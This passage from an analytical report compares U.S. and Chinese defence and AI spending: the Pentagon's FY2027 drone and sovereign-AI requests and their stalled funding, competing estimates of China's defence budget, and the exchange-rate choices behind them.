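Unlike the other rows, the last row counts command networks as well as AI, and much of the money would cover several years.

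### Three figures near $54 billion

The administration requested $1.5 trillion for defence in fiscal 2027, of which $1.15 trillion would come through the annual appropriations bills. The other $350 billion is mandatory funding, which Congress would have to pass through reconciliation, a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate.

Three figures for drones in this request look almost the same but cover different things:

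- **$53.6 billion** is for Drone Dominance, an initiative to buy and support autonomous systems on a large scale. All of it is mandatory funding.
- **$54.6 billion** is the most that the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG) would receive. The Pentagon set up this team in 2025 to succeed Replicator, a Biden-era effort to field thousands of cheap drones. The sum consists of the Drone Dominance money and about $1 billion from yearly appropriations.
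- **$54.0 billion** is for autonomous and remotely operated systems across the whole department. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Understanding the President’s FY 2027 Budget Request for the Department of War* (2026), it includes $39.2 billion of the Drone Dominance money.

The third figure excludes the $14.4 billion of Drone Dominance that would pay for defences against drones. MeriTalk reports that the department wants a total of $20.6 billion for such defences. Adding this to the $54.0 billion gives $74.6 billion, which matches the "more than $70 billion" that officials announced for drones and counter-drone weapons. Adding the DAWG's budget to this total would count tens of billions of dollars twice.

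The DAWG received $225.9 million in fiscal 2026, so the $54.6 billion request would multiply its budget about 240 times. The request is about 3.6 percent of the $1.5 trillion defence budget, not the 15 percent that some reports give. The 15 percent figure probably comes from dividing by the wrong total, since $53.6 billion is 15.3 percent of the $350 billion in mandatory funding.

Little of the Drone Dominance money would pay for AI in the narrow sense:

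| Part of Drone Dominance | Amount | What it would pay for |
|---|---|---|
| Asset purchases | $16.9 billion | Unmanned systems for air, land and sea |
| Counter-drone defences | $14.4 billion | Protection for more than 250 sites, including interceptors |
| Contested logistics | $13.5 billion | Leased sites, containers and commercial transport |
| Collaborative autonomy | $4.5 billion | Software and controls that let systems work together |
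| Force generation | $4.3 billion | Operators, exercises and upkeep |

Collaborative autonomy is the part closest to AI, and it makes up about 8 percent of the total.

The Pentagon put the whole $53.6 billion in its research account, under a heading for prototypes. Lieutenant General Steven Whitney, one of the officials who presented the budget, defended this by saying that drone technology changes within weeks, so the DAWG would not be buying "one set baseline" for years. He added that the military can buy items with research money but typically doesn't use it to buy a large lot of one thing. That is a reasonable case for the software, but it is much harder to make for leased logistics sites or for nearly $17 billion of purchases intended to create "operational mass". Counting the whole account as research would greatly overstate the American side in a comparison of Chinese and U.S. military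 research.

The figures also cover different periods. The budget book calls Drone Dominance a "multi-year investment", but its unclassified text gives no spending schedule. If the Pentagon spent the $39.2 billion evenly over five years, the autonomous systems figure for 2027 would be about $22.6 billion instead of $54.0 billion. That would be about 1.7 times the $13.4 billion it sought for 2026, rather than four times.

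### Is sovereign AI $46 billion or $4.2 billion?

Reports on the 2027 request give two very different prices for "sovereign AI infrastructure", the Pentagon's plan to build its own large-scale computing for AI. The department's line-by-line list of mandatory funding accounts for both:

| Account | Organisation | Name of the budget line | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations and maintenance | Defense Information Systems Agency | The agency's general line | $12.3 billion |
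| Procurement | Defense Information Systems Agency | Sovereign AI Infrastructure | $4.2 billion |
| Procurement | Office of the Secretary of Defense | Major Equipment | $29.5 billion |
| Total | | | $46.0 billion |

The right figure for the programme is $46 billion, of which $4.2 billion is one part. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military's own AI infrastructure* took its figure from the Pentagon's list of procurement lines, where only the $4.2 billion line carries the programme's name. A search of that list for "sovereign" would miss the $29.5 billion under "Major Equipment", and the operations money is in another document. MeriTalk also gave $4.2 billion when only the first budget documents were available, and reported $46 billion once the Pentagon had released more detail.

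The Pentagon wants the money because its units have been buying clusters of graphics processors piecemeal, which it calls inefficient and unsustainable. It would replace them with shared regional computing centres in the United States and abroad, and with smaller containerised systems for use in the field. The plan also pays for some facilities that contractors would own and operate, so Defence Blog is only partly right to take "sovereign" to mean computing that the government owns outright.

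Excluding sovereign AI, the $58.5 billion for AI and command networks comes to $12.5 billion. Of this, $6.8 billion would go to building AI into existing platforms and systems, $2.2 billion to AI research, and $2.3 billion to the Maven Smart System and the Joint Fires Network, which support command and control. The published summaries do not explain the remaining $1.2 billion or so.

Even $12.5 billion is nearly seven times the $1.8 billion requested for 2025, but much of the difference could again come from how AI spending is defined. The $6.8 billion covers AI for "military and business activities" as varied as sensing, communication and automation. Some of that work probably existed before 2027 under other names, and the Pentagon has not published a 2026 figure on the same basis, so the underlying growth could be large or modest.

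### What Congress had enacted by December 2026

A budget request shows only what an administration wants. Congress then appropriates money, the Pentagon obligates it by signing contracts, and an outlay follows when the government pays the bill. A long time can pass between these steps. In 2025 Congress used reconciliation to give the Pentagon about $150 billion, and only half of it was under contract almost a year later, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*.

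Congress had not passed a full-year defence budget for 2027 by early December 2026. The government was funded until 11 December by a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that largely keeps spending at the previous year's level. Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026) reported on 24 November that the House had passed three of the twelve regular spending bills and the Senate none. The White House was already preparing for another stopgap to last until 31 March, according to Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026).

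At its 2026 funding rate, the DAWG would have received about $45 million between 1 October and 11 December. A stopgap based on the previous year's budget provides nothing for Sovereign AI, which had no funding in 2025 or 2026. Stopgap laws don't extend reconciliation money either.

The large sums therefore depended on the $350 billion reconciliation bill, whose prospects worsened quickly. On 18 November the Senate majority leader, John Thune, called it an "open question" whether Republicans had the votes, according to CBS News' *Thune says it's still an "open question" whether Senate GOP can pass*. Mike Rogers, who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, said the bill was "not going to happen" but that a version with around $100 billion for defence might do better, as Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Says $350 Billion Defense Reconciliation Bill ‘Not Going To Happen’* reported. The request's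 section on AI and autonomy comes to $102.5 billion, which alone would use up Rogers's smaller bill. By early December even the smaller bill appeared unable to pass, judging by Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request ‘Cannot Be Cut’*, and Democrats were due to take control of Congress in January.

Funding was also uncertain for the autonomous warfare command that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth plans. Its start-up money, like the equipment money, was supposed to come from the reconciliation bill, according to *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command* (Myers, 2026).

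In November, the Republican majority on the Senate Appropriations Committee released a much smaller alternative, a defence bill that would move nearly $69 billion of the mandatory request into yearly appropriations. The DAWG would get an additional $3 billion, within a total of $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone systems, according to Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Defense, 2027*. The $3 billion is 13 times what the group received in 2026 but about a twentieth of the request. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* lists Golden Dome missile defence, autonomous systems and munitions among the priorities that would move, but not AI infrastructure.

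Appropriators in both chambers objected to the administration's reliance on reconciliation. House appropriators called it "risky and uncoordinated", and the Senate committee argued that one-time money gives companies no reason to build up production. The Senate committee's objection applies well to drones, since the Pentagon wants its purchases to persuade manufacturers to expand. It applies less to data centres, where a large initial payment makes more sense, although they would still need power, staff and new chips after the money ran out.

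As of December 2026, the last full-year figure that Congress had enacted for the DAWG was $225.9 million. Under the law at that time, it was false to say that the United States was spending $54.6 billion on autonomous warfare. Total U.S. drone spending is larger than the DAWG's budget, however, because the services also have their own programmes.

### Contracts with AI companies

The Pentagon buys some of its AI from the companies that make the best-known commercial models. In 2025 it signed agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. Even if it pays the full $800 million, that is less than 2 percent of the $46 billion sought for computing infrastructure. The department also runs its own generative AI platform, GenAI.mil, and asked for money to develop it further in 2027.

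The budget does not show how much goes to commercial developers in total. The $6.8 billion for building AI into military systems covers both the department's own technology and commercial products, and the published summaries don't separate them. A software company may also be paid as a subcontractor to a larger arms firm. Auditors have not supplied a total either. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* examined a sample of 13 purchases from selected federal agencies, which can show how agencies buy AI but not how much they spend.

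The other main route for commercial technology is the Defense Innovation Unit, for which the administration requested $956 million to prototype and field dual-use products.

### An American form of fusion?

The 2027 request would make the Pentagon more of an investor as well as a buyer. It includes $1 billion for a National Security Investment Fund, which would buy stakes in dual-use technologies, including AI hardware and quantum computing. Congress would provide seed money once, and the fund would then be financed by its returns and the sale of government assets. The Pentagon describes its equity tools using the phrase "patient capital", which Chinese leaders also use for their guidance funds.

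The Pentagon's Office of Strategic Capital would receive another $20 billion to support loans to companies. This is a credit subsidy, which covers the government's expected cost of lending, and it would support loans made under the $200 billion of lending authority that Congress granted in 2025. The $200 billion is a limit on loans that companies are supposed to repay, so counting it as spending would repeat the mistake of commentators who treated the targets of Chinese guidance funds as spending. The office also hopes to "crowd in" private investors, much as Chinese officials hope to attract "social capital".

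A new Economic Defense Unit, with $189 million, would coordinate these tools. Supporters of the comparison with China can point out that the U.S. government scouts for civilian technology, lends to companies, buys shares in them and has an office to direct the effort.

But the resemblance is mostly in the tools. The Economic Defense Unit would coordinate the Pentagon's own authorities, whereas China's fusion commission was set up to coordinate the military, civilian ministries and local governments. AI is also a minor purpose of the American funds. The request's largest industrial item is $48.7 billion for critical minerals, and AI hardware is one of many things the $1 billion investment fund could buy, while China's National AI Industry Investment Fund alone has $8.2 billion.

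The American plan was also mostly unfunded. The investment fund, the $20 billion for loans and the Economic Defense Unit were all in the mandatory request, so they depended on the same stalled bill as sovereign AI. The lending authority from 2025, however, was already law.

The United States therefore has a loose form of fusion, in which the military buys from civilian companies and has begun to finance some of them. It has no national policy of joining the military and civilian economies, and its AI companies earn most of their money outside defence. As with the company in Hangzhou, a Pentagon contract with OpenAI counts as military spending, but private investment in OpenAI does not.

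## Why do estimates of China's total defence spending differ so much?

The $1.6 billion estimate of the PLA's annual AI spending is 1.9 percent of an equipment budget, so any error in that budget produces a proportional error in the AI estimate. Analysts disagree widely about how much China spends on its armed forces. For 2022, Beijing announced about $230 billion, while a researcher at a Washington think tank estimated $711 billion.

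Part of the gap comes from military costs that Beijing keeps outside the official defence budget. The rest comes from the rate researchers choose for converting yuan into dollars. Where they have published their calculations, this choice usually accounts for more of the gap.

### The published totals

China's official defence budget for 2026 is about $277 billion, up 7 percent, the smallest increase since 2021, according to China Daily's *China proposes 7% increase in defense budget for 2026* (2026).

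SIPRI (2026), a Stockholm institute that tracks military spending worldwide, estimates that China spent $336 billion in 2025, about a third more than Beijing announced. It puts American spending at $954 billion. At market exchange rates, which both figures use, the United States spent 2.8 times as much as China, down from 3.2 times in 2024. Chinese spending grew by 7.4 percent after inflation, while American spending fell by 7.5 percent, mainly because Washington provided no new emergency money for military aid to Ukraine. SIPRI counts such aid as the donor's military spending.

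The Pentagon released its 2025 annual report to Congress on the Chinese military on 23 December, according to Erickson's *Department of War Just Released 2025 China Military Power Report* (2025). Officials wrote of a "broad consensus" that China's announced budget omits some spending, according to Air Force Times' *China's military buildup makes US increasingly vulnerable, DOD says* (2025). They thought real spending might be 32 to 63 percent higher, according to CSIS. Based on the official 2024 budget of about $231 billion, that would be $305 billion to $377 billion.

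A year earlier, the Pentagon had estimated that China spent 40 to 90 percent more than its official budget, or $330 billion to $450 billion (Bertuca 2024, *DOD estimates actual Chinese military spending between $330B and $450B*). The dollar figures correspond to a budget of about $236 billion, not the $220 billion Beijing announced for 2023. In 2002 the Pentagon suspected China was spending up to four times its official budget, so its estimates have since moved much closer to Beijing's.

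Most of the higher totals come from researchers who adjust for China's lower prices. *Estimating Foreign Military Investment* (Yerger, Hodgins and Ma, 2024), a study from the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, put Chinese spending in 2020 at about $500 billion. Mackenzie Eaglen of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI) estimated $711 billion for 2022, which Newsweek's *'True Size' of China's Military Budget Could Match US Spending* compared with a U.S. budget of $742 billion. Senator Dan Sullivan has cited an internal government estimate of roughly $700 billion. Heritage Foundation analysts, in *Cold War Lessons for Estimating the Chinese Defense Budget*, could only guess how officials had reached that figure.

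The most detailed reply to these totals is *Estimating China's Defense Spending* (2024), by Fravel, Gilboy and Heginbotham, who all have ties to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The paper also adjusts for prices but estimates spending at $471 billion for 2024.

| Estimate | Year | China (billion dollars) | United States (billion dollars) | China as a share of the U.S. | Conversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
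| SIPRI | 2025 | 336 | 954 | 35% | Market rate |
| Pentagon, from its percentages | 2024 | 305–377 | | | Not stated |
| Fravel and colleagues | 2024 | 471 | 1,229–1,319 | 36–38% | Separate rates for pay, operations and equipment |
| Yerger and colleagues | 2020 | about 500 | 757 | 66% | One blended military rate |
| Eaglen | 2022 | 711 | 742 | 96% | Adjusted for labour costs and prices |

Estimates of U.S. defence spending vary almost as much as estimates of China's. Congress appropriated $842 billion in the main defence bill for fiscal 2025, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2026* (2025), $112 billion less than SIPRI's figure for U.S. spending in 2025. A ratio between the two countries' spending therefore means little unless both totals cover the same things.

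### What Beijing leaves out

Fravel and colleagues list the military costs they believe the official budget omits. Beijing publishes some of these amounts elsewhere, such as the budget of the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force. The researchers had to estimate others.

| Item, 2024 | Billion yuan | Billion dollars, market rate | Billion dollars, adjusted for prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official defence budget | 1,670.0 | 232.0 | 321.0 |
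| People's Armed Police | 183.7 | 25.5 | 30.9 |
| Coast Guard | 19.3 | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| Defence construction | 5.2 | 0.7 | 2.2 |
| Pensions and support for families | 267.2 | 37.1 | 79.2 |
| Additional defence research | 250.5 | 34.8 | 34.8 |
| Total | 2,396 | 333 | 471 |

The items omitted from the official budget add 726 billion yuan, or 43 percent, to it. At the market exchange rate they raise the total by $101 billion, and adjusting for prices adds another $138 billion. The table has no line for what provincial governments spend on local bases. It also excludes civilian space programmes, national intelligence and nuclear warheads. Fravel and colleagues left the same items out of the American total, and they think including warheads would have favoured the United States.

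Pensions are the largest omitted item, but research matters most for AI. Yerger and colleagues think that the official budget covers research at the PLA's own institutes but not at other agencies, universities and defence companies. They estimated the missing research as follows:

1. The central government budgeted 379 billion yuan for science and technology in 2021. Agencies that published their accounts had spent 248 billion of it, which left 131 billion for those that did not, such as the Ministry of State Security and the China National Space Administration. The researchers assumed that 90 percent of the remainder was military, or 118 billion yuan.
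2. They took 105 universities that the Australian Strategic Policy Institute had rated for security risk. They assumed that defence accounted for half of the research budget at the riskiest and a tenth at the least risky, which gave about 105 billion yuan.
3. They counted half of the research spending of twelve state defence conglomerates, or about 40 billion yuan.

These add up to roughly 262 billion yuan, or $38 billion at the market rate. The university step is the least convincing. The 50 percent comes from anecdotes, mainly the Harbin Institute of Technology, which spent 52 percent of its research budget on defence in 2018. The average American university gets 8.2 percent of its research money from the Pentagon, although Georgia Tech gets 56 percent. The Australian institute's ratings also measure risk rather than spending.

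In the third step, Yerger and colleagues assumed that half of Chinese defence companies' business was military. Employees of these companies had said in interviews that 30 to 40 percent was purely military, but Yerger and colleagues raised the share because some of the civilian products could have military uses under military-civil fusion. This counts products the military might use as if it had paid for them, and the record of how fusion works in practice gives little support for doing so.

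Even so, the result is close to the 251 billion yuan that Fravel and colleagues estimated for 2024 by other means, so missing research cannot explain why one team's total for China is so much higher relative to the American total. The official budget is not absurdly small either. SIPRI's estimate for China, which includes items the budget omits, is only 1.7 percent of GDP, and Japan spends 1.4 percent. The Heritage Foundation's *China's Defense Budget Is Bigger Than You Think* (2025) nevertheless calls it implausible that China spends only 1.5 percent.

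### What Washington leaves out

The United States also pays for military costs outside the Pentagon's budget. In 2024 the Department of Veterans Affairs had $369 billion and the Coast Guard $14 billion, compared with $846 billion for the Pentagon. Fravel and colleagues found that such items make up 31 to 36 percent of American defence spending and 30 percent of China's. If they had added these items only for China, it would have appeared to spend 56 percent as much as the United States instead of 36 to 38 percent.

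Fravel and colleagues accuse earlier researchers of comparing mismatched budgets. Frederico Bartels, in the Heritage Foundation's *China's Defense Budget in Context*, concluded that China's spending was 87 percent of America's. According to Fravel and colleagues, he excluded research from the Pentagon's budget but compared it with a Chinese total that included research from outside the official budget.

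Their own comparison also has a weakness, because it counts veterans' hospitals and disability payments, which are a cost of past wars but add little to the forces either country could use now. Without veterans' spending, China's total would be about $392 billion and America's $860 billion to $950 billion. That puts China at 41 to 46 percent of the American level, still far from parity. The figure is rough because each country also pays some pensions from its main defence budget.

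### Converting yuan into dollars

Market exchange rates reflect trade and investment between countries, so they are a poor guide to the prices of things that aren't traded across borders. If a haircut costs 30 yuan in Chengdu and $20 in Chicago, then 1.5 yuan buys as much haircut as a dollar does, whatever the market rate. Purchasing power parity (PPP) is a conversion rate based on this kind of price comparison, usually for a large basket of goods and services. The fewer yuan per dollar, the more dollars a Chinese budget appears to be worth.

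A single PPP rate for the whole economy averages over very different prices. Suppose a small coastal force spends 84 million yuan on each of three items, and the market rate is 7 yuan to the dollar:

- A soldier earns 8,400 yuan a month, and an American of the same rank earns $3,000. The right rate for pay is 2.8.
- A patrol ship costs 600 million yuan in a Chinese yard, and a comparable one would cost $100 million in an American yard. The right rate for ships is 6.
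- The force buys its AI chips abroad at the world price, so the right rate for chips is the market rate of 7.

| Item | Own rate | Value at own rate | Value at 4.2, economy-wide | Value at 7, market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers' pay | 2.8 | $30 million | $20 million | $12 million |
| Domestic ships | 6 | $14 million | $20 million | $12 million |
| Imported chips | 7 | $12 million | $20 million | $12 million |
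| Total | | $56 million | $60 million | $36 million |

With these invented numbers, the economy-wide rate overstates the total by only 7 percent, but it values the chips at $20 million when the money buys $12 million worth. The market rate gives the right value for the chips but badly understates the value of the soldiers.

### Which rate for soldiers, and which for ships?

Real rates are spread even more widely than the ones in the example. Most of the dispute over China's total comes down to the rates for pay and for equipment:

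| What the rate applies to | Yuan per dollar |
|---|---|
| Currency market, 2017 | 6.8 |
| Whole economy, World Bank, 2017 | 4.2 |
| Machinery and equipment, World Bank, 2017 | 9.3 |
| Military equipment, Yerger and colleagues | 4.78 |
| Military pay, from sergeants' salaries | 2.7 |
| Military pay, Yerger and colleagues | 1.87 |
| Military pay, Robertson, 2019 | 1.2 |

The Australian economist Peter Robertson devised military-specific exchange rates because he thought market exchange rates did not reflect how cheaply China could hire soldiers. He worked from each country's wages as a share of GDP and adjusted for differences in skill, rather than comparing pay scales directly.

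Fravel and colleagues tested the result against a sergeant's salary. A Chinese sergeant earns about 7,300 yuan a month and an American one about $2,730, which gives a rate of 2.7 yuan to the dollar. At Robertson's rate of 1.2, the Chinese sergeant would count as earning about $6,080 a month, more than twice the American's pay. At the rate of 1.87 that Yerger and colleagues calculated with a version of Robertson's method, he would count as earning about $3,900. Their own check across several ranks gave 2.16, which they considered close enough to 1.87.

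Robertson revised his assumptions in 2022 and 2023, and his newer results are closer to SIPRI's. Fravel and colleagues complain that the revisions have received much less attention than the 2019 figures, which circulated in Washington.

They also doubt that a common price for soldiers makes sense. PPP compares the price of the same thing in two places, but a two-year conscript is not equivalent to an American professional with ten years' service. Yerger and colleagues partly adjust for this difference with an index of schooling, although years of schooling are a poor measure of military training.

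The World Bank's rate for equipment implies that China pays more than the United States for machinery, even though China is known for cheap manufacturing. Fravel and colleagues explain that Chinese factories depend on imported machine tools and components, and that tariffs, sanctions and the cost of learning to use foreign technology all raise prices. But the rate mostly covers civilian goods, such as computers, vehicles and mining machines, so it may be a poor guide to the price of a warship that a Chinese yard builds with Chinese steel. Yerger and colleagues assumed that about 65 percent of China's military procurement, and most of its military research, is not traded internationally. They applied an economy-wide PPP rate to that part of procurement and to all of the research.

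Fravel and colleagues acknowledge a case for using the market exchange rate for equipment. The choice of rate matters less than the dispute over it suggests. China told the United Nations that equipment took 37 percent of its military budget in 2020. If that share held in 2024, converting equipment at the market rate would raise Fravel and colleagues' total from $471 billion to about $490 billion. Using the rate of 4.78 yuan per dollar that Yerger and colleagues prefer would raise it to about $535 billion, still well short of $700 billion.

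Yerger and colleagues' estimate of $500 billion is high almost entirely because of the rate they used to convert yuan to dollars. They combined their rates for pay, operations and equipment into a blended rate of 3.67 yuan to the dollar and applied it to a total of 1.83 trillion yuan. At the market rate of 6.9, the same total would come to $265 billion.

Fravel and colleagues also argue that if China had been spending nearly $700 billion a year, they would expect it to have more modern aircraft, nuclear submarines and naval tonnage than it does. But navies are built over decades, so a country that had only recently caught up in spending would still have the smaller fleet. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence against claims that China caught up years ago than against claims that it did so recently.

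The choice of exchange rate should matter less over time. In 2005 a yuan was worth 2.4 times its market value at the economy-wide purchasing power parity rate, but by 2017 this had fallen to 1.6 times as Chinese prices rose towards world levels.

### A rate for AI

AI spending has an unusual mix of prices, so an economy-wide conversion rate can misstate it. Suppose the coastal force starts an AI project and spends 70 million yuan on imported chips and 14 million on engineers, who for simplicity earn the same fraction of American pay as its soldiers. Converted at separate rates, the chips come to $10 million and the engineers to $5 million, for a total of $15 million. The economy-wide rate of 4.2 yuan to the dollar gives $20 million, which is a third too much.

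U.S. export controls could increase the error. China may have to buy restricted chips from smugglers, who charge extra for the risk. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators in December 2026 that he believed such smuggling had happened. If the military pays 50 percent more than the world price for the chips, they should be converted at 10.5 yuan to the dollar. The whole project would then be worth about $11.7 million, and the economy-wide rate would overstate its value by about 70 percent.

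Converting at the market exchange rate can also understate spending, as it would for a contract for labelling drone footage, which pays mostly for Chinese labour. Choosing the right rate for an AI total therefore requires knowing how much went on hardware and how much on people, and that split can't be worked out from the published Chinese figures.

### Pricing Chinese weapons at American costs

In December 2026 the Long Term Strategy Group, a defence consultancy in Washington, estimated that China had spent $158 billion on military equipment in 2024, about $6 billion more than the Pentagon. It estimated that China first took the lead in 2022, by about $3 billion. CBS News, which had exclusive access to the study, reported on it in *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says*.

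According to the Hindustan Times, the consultancy's founder, Jacqueline Deal, says the study estimated what the United States would have to pay for comparable systems, rather than converting Chinese spending into dollars. The CIA did much the same with the Soviet Union during the Cold War, when it had no usable Soviet accounts. Its analysts counted Soviet equipment and worked out what it would cost to build in America.

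If a frigate costs China 2.1 billion yuan, or $300 million at a market rate of 7 yuan to the dollar, and a comparable ship would cost $700 million in an American yard, this method records $700 million. The method doesn't depend on which ministry paid, so omissions from the budget don't affect the result. But the $158 billion is the value of Chinese equipment at American prices, and China may have paid far less. If American shipbuilding prices rose, the Chinese total would rise even if the PLA bought nothing extra.

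Critics had already argued that Deal's earlier use of PPP, and similar work by others, overstated Chinese spending. CBS News quoted Michael Swaine of the Quincy Institute, who wrote in 2022, four years before the study, that "threat inflation" was a major problem in judging China's military.

Deal's reply that she converted nothing fairly describes her method but answers only part of the objection. Pricing the frigate at $700 million amounts to converting its cost at 3 yuan to the dollar. The study in effect uses a separate PPP rate for every weapon, and each rate depends on judging the Chinese and American systems comparable. If China spent 37 percent of its official 2024 budget on equipment, the $158 billion implies an average rate of about 3.9 yuan to the dollar. At the market rate, that equipment spending would come to about $86 billion. Purchases outside the official budget could account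 for some of the difference.

Evidence on Chinese prices is thin. La Nouvelle Tribune's *La Chine dépense plus que les États-Unis en achats d'armements* (2026) reports that Deal points to satellite images of a Chengdu Aircraft Corporation site that expanded between 2019 and 2024, probably to produce the J-20 stealth fighter in large numbers. A larger factory is good evidence of rising output but not of what each aircraft costs, and satellite images show neither output nor cost for AI software.

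The American side of the comparison is also uncertain. The study implies that the Pentagon spent about $152 billion on equipment in 2024, but U.S. budget documents give procurement funding of $171.1 billion for that fiscal year, according to Janes. The higher figure would put the United States $13 billion ahead of China. The study may have counted money paid out during the year instead of money Congress granted, which would be reasonable, but the press accounts don't explain the difference. Errors in the prices of ships and aircraft could also erase the 4 percent lead that the study gives China. It is safer to conclude that, at American prices, the two countries were buying roughly similar amounts of equipment.

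That conclusion is compatible with a large American lead in total spending, because the Pentagon spends much more on operating and maintaining what it already has.

### One share, six bases

If AI's share stays at 1.9 percent and only the equipment budget changes, the 2021 estimate of PLA spending on AI moves as follows:

| Equipment budget | Billion dollars | AI at 1.9 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to the UN for 2020 (480 billion yuan), at the World Bank's machinery rate of 9.3 | 52 | $1.0 billion |
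| The same 480 billion yuan, at the market rate of 6.9 | 70 | $1.3 billion |
| Original estimate, from the official 2021 budget | 86 | $1.6 billion |
| 2020 with omitted spending (874 billion yuan), at the market rate | 127 | $2.4 billion |
| Long Term Strategy Group, 2024, at American prices | 158 | $3.0 billion |
| 2020 with omitted spending, at 4.78 | 183 | $3.5 billion |

The highest result is three and a half times the lowest, although none of the rows contains new information about AI. Yerger and colleagues reached the 874 billion yuan figure by adding omitted spending, including research, to the reported equipment budget. AI's share of the added money may well be higher than 1.9 percent.

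The last two rows are the least suitable for AI because they value every yuan as if it bought Chinese ships or engineers' time, which overstates PLA spending on imported chips. The market-rate rows, with and without the omitted spending, give a more defensible range of $1.3 billion to $2.4 billion, if the 1.9 percent figure is right.

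## Which country spends more on AI, category by category?

The United States spends far more on AI than China once company spending is included. China leads in state equity investment, which has no close American equivalent. For civilian government research and military AI, the ranking depends on what counts as AI, and the Chinese figures are too old to settle it.

A research team affiliated with the China Finance 40 Forum, a Chinese think tank, produced the broadest estimate. It projected 2026 AI-related spending of about $220 billion in China and $840 billion in the United States, according to The Korea Times' *China-US AI investment gap narrower than figures suggest*. NITRD, which coordinates U.S. federal computing research, publishes a yearly total for civilian research. The table sets these figures beside the estimates from earlier sections. A blank cell means nobody appears to have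 published a figure.

| Kind of money | China | United States | Source | Confidence | Do the two cells measure the same thing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian public R&D | $1.7–5.7 billion (2018) | $3.0 billion (fiscal 2024) | Acharya and Arnold; NITRD | Low for China, high for the U.S. | Roughly, but six years apart |
| Narrow defence AI | | $0.8–1.3 billion (2020) | CSET | Medium | No Chinese figure |
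| Broad defence AI | $1.6–2.7 billion (2018–2021) | $2.5–4.8 billion (2020) | Fedasiuk and colleagues; CSET | Low for China, medium for the U.S. | Partly, since the low Chinese figure is for purchases and the high one for research |
| State equity investment | $184 billion in total (2000–2023) | | Beraja and colleagues | Medium | No U.S. figure |
| Total, including companies | $220 billion (2026, projected) | $840 billion (2026, projected) | China Finance 40 Forum, in The Korea Times | High for the ranking, low for the ratio | Probably not |

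The rows overlap, so adding them up would count some money twice. For instance, if a Chinese start-up spends a state fund's investment on servers, that money would appear in both of the last two rows.

### Civilian government research

By NITRD's count, Congress provided $2.98 billion for AI research outside defence in fiscal 2024, slightly less than the $3.12 billion that agencies spent in 2023. The administration requested $3.32 billion for 2025. Projects mainly about AI, such as research on general machine learning methods, made up $1.79 billion of the 2024 total. The rest was AI work within other fields, such as robotics and data management.

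Acharya and Arnold's estimate for China also grows when robots and "smart" systems are counted. On the strict definition, the estimates are $1.7 billion for China and $1.8 billion for the United States. On the loose one, they are $5.7 billion and $3.0 billion.

But the Chinese figures are from 2018, and U.S. spending rose steeply afterwards. The administration requested $654.4 million for projects mainly about AI for 2020, a third of the request for 2025. China was therefore probably ahead around 2019, though this is uncertain. A stricter count would lower the Chinese estimate, which also includes local government spending, while the U.S. estimate covers only federal money.

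American figures can vary a lot too. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts AI-related federal grants at $5.05 billion for 2024, about 70 percent more than NITRD's total. Its figure comes from a search of award records and counts the money that agencies committed to a project once AI appeared in it. Health agencies awarded 42 percent, so the total probably includes many medical projects that use AI as a tool. The Defense Department awarded only 2 percent.

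U.S. civilian spending in 2024 was thus between $1.8 billion and about $4.9 billion, depending on the definition, which is almost the same range as the Chinese estimate for 2018. Chinese spending has probably grown since then, so China may well be ahead today, but no published figure shows this.

The newest American numbers are harder to interpret. The National Science and Technology Council's *Supplement to the President's FY 2026 Budget Request* (2026) lists a request of $2.8 billion for AI research, which looks like a cut from 2025. The agencies reporting in this category include the Department of War and its research agency, DARPA, so the total may include military money, which would make the civilian part smaller.

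Buntz (2026), in *The White House just proposed $1.5 trillion for Defense funding*, reported that the 2027 request included $1.2 billion for AI supercomputers and a 10 percent cut to research outside defence. Counting the supercomputers as research could hide a cut in grants.

### The 2020 military figures

In 2021 Fedasiuk and colleagues wrote that if the PLA spent between $1.6 billion and $2.7 billion a year on AI, its spending was "likely on par" with the U.S. military's. For the U.S. military, they cited estimates of $0.8 billion to $1.3 billion for AI in 2020, and another $1.7 billion to $3.5 billion for unmanned and autonomous systems.

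China's spending was above the first American figure but probably below the sum of the two. The broader American figure is the better comparison because 121 of the 343 Chinese contracts were for intelligent or autonomous vehicles, including a $900,000 Ground Force order for "drone swarm targets". Fedasiuk and colleagues found it difficult to separate remotely piloted aircraft from autonomous ones, so some of the drones may contain little AI.

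| Comparison | China (billion dollars) | United States (billion dollars) | China relative to the U.S. |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese count with vehicles, U.S. count without | 1.6–2.7 | 0.8–1.3 | 1.2 to 3.4 times |
| Both with vehicles | 1.6–2.7 | 2.5–4.8 | 0.3 to 1.1 times |
| Both without vehicles | about 1.0 | 0.8–1.3 | 0.8 to 1.3 times |
| Both with vehicles, Chinese research added to purchases | 1.9–4.3 | 2.5–4.8 | 0.4 to 1.7 times |

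The third row best supports the "on par" claim. Its Chinese figure is the earlier recalculation without vehicle contracts, and it also relies on the doubtful assumption that AI's share of contracts equals its share of spending. The last row adds estimated Chinese military AI research to the purchases, because the American figures cover both. The ranges in that row overlap so much that either country could be ahead.

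The two militaries were therefore "on par" only in the sense that both were spending low billions of dollars. The evidence is too imprecise to tell equal spending from an American lead of two to one. It does count against the claim that the PLA was far ahead, which would require comparing Chinese spending on drones and software with American spending on software alone.

The Chinese sample probably also misses the most expensive drones. Its largest AI contract with a published price was worth about $3 million, for a platform that manages drone data. The U.S. Navy wanted $447 million for large unmanned surface vessels in 2020. China's big drone programmes must cost far more than anything in the sample, so some of the American lead in the second row may come from gaps in what the PLA publishes.

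### Published contracts in 2023 and 2024

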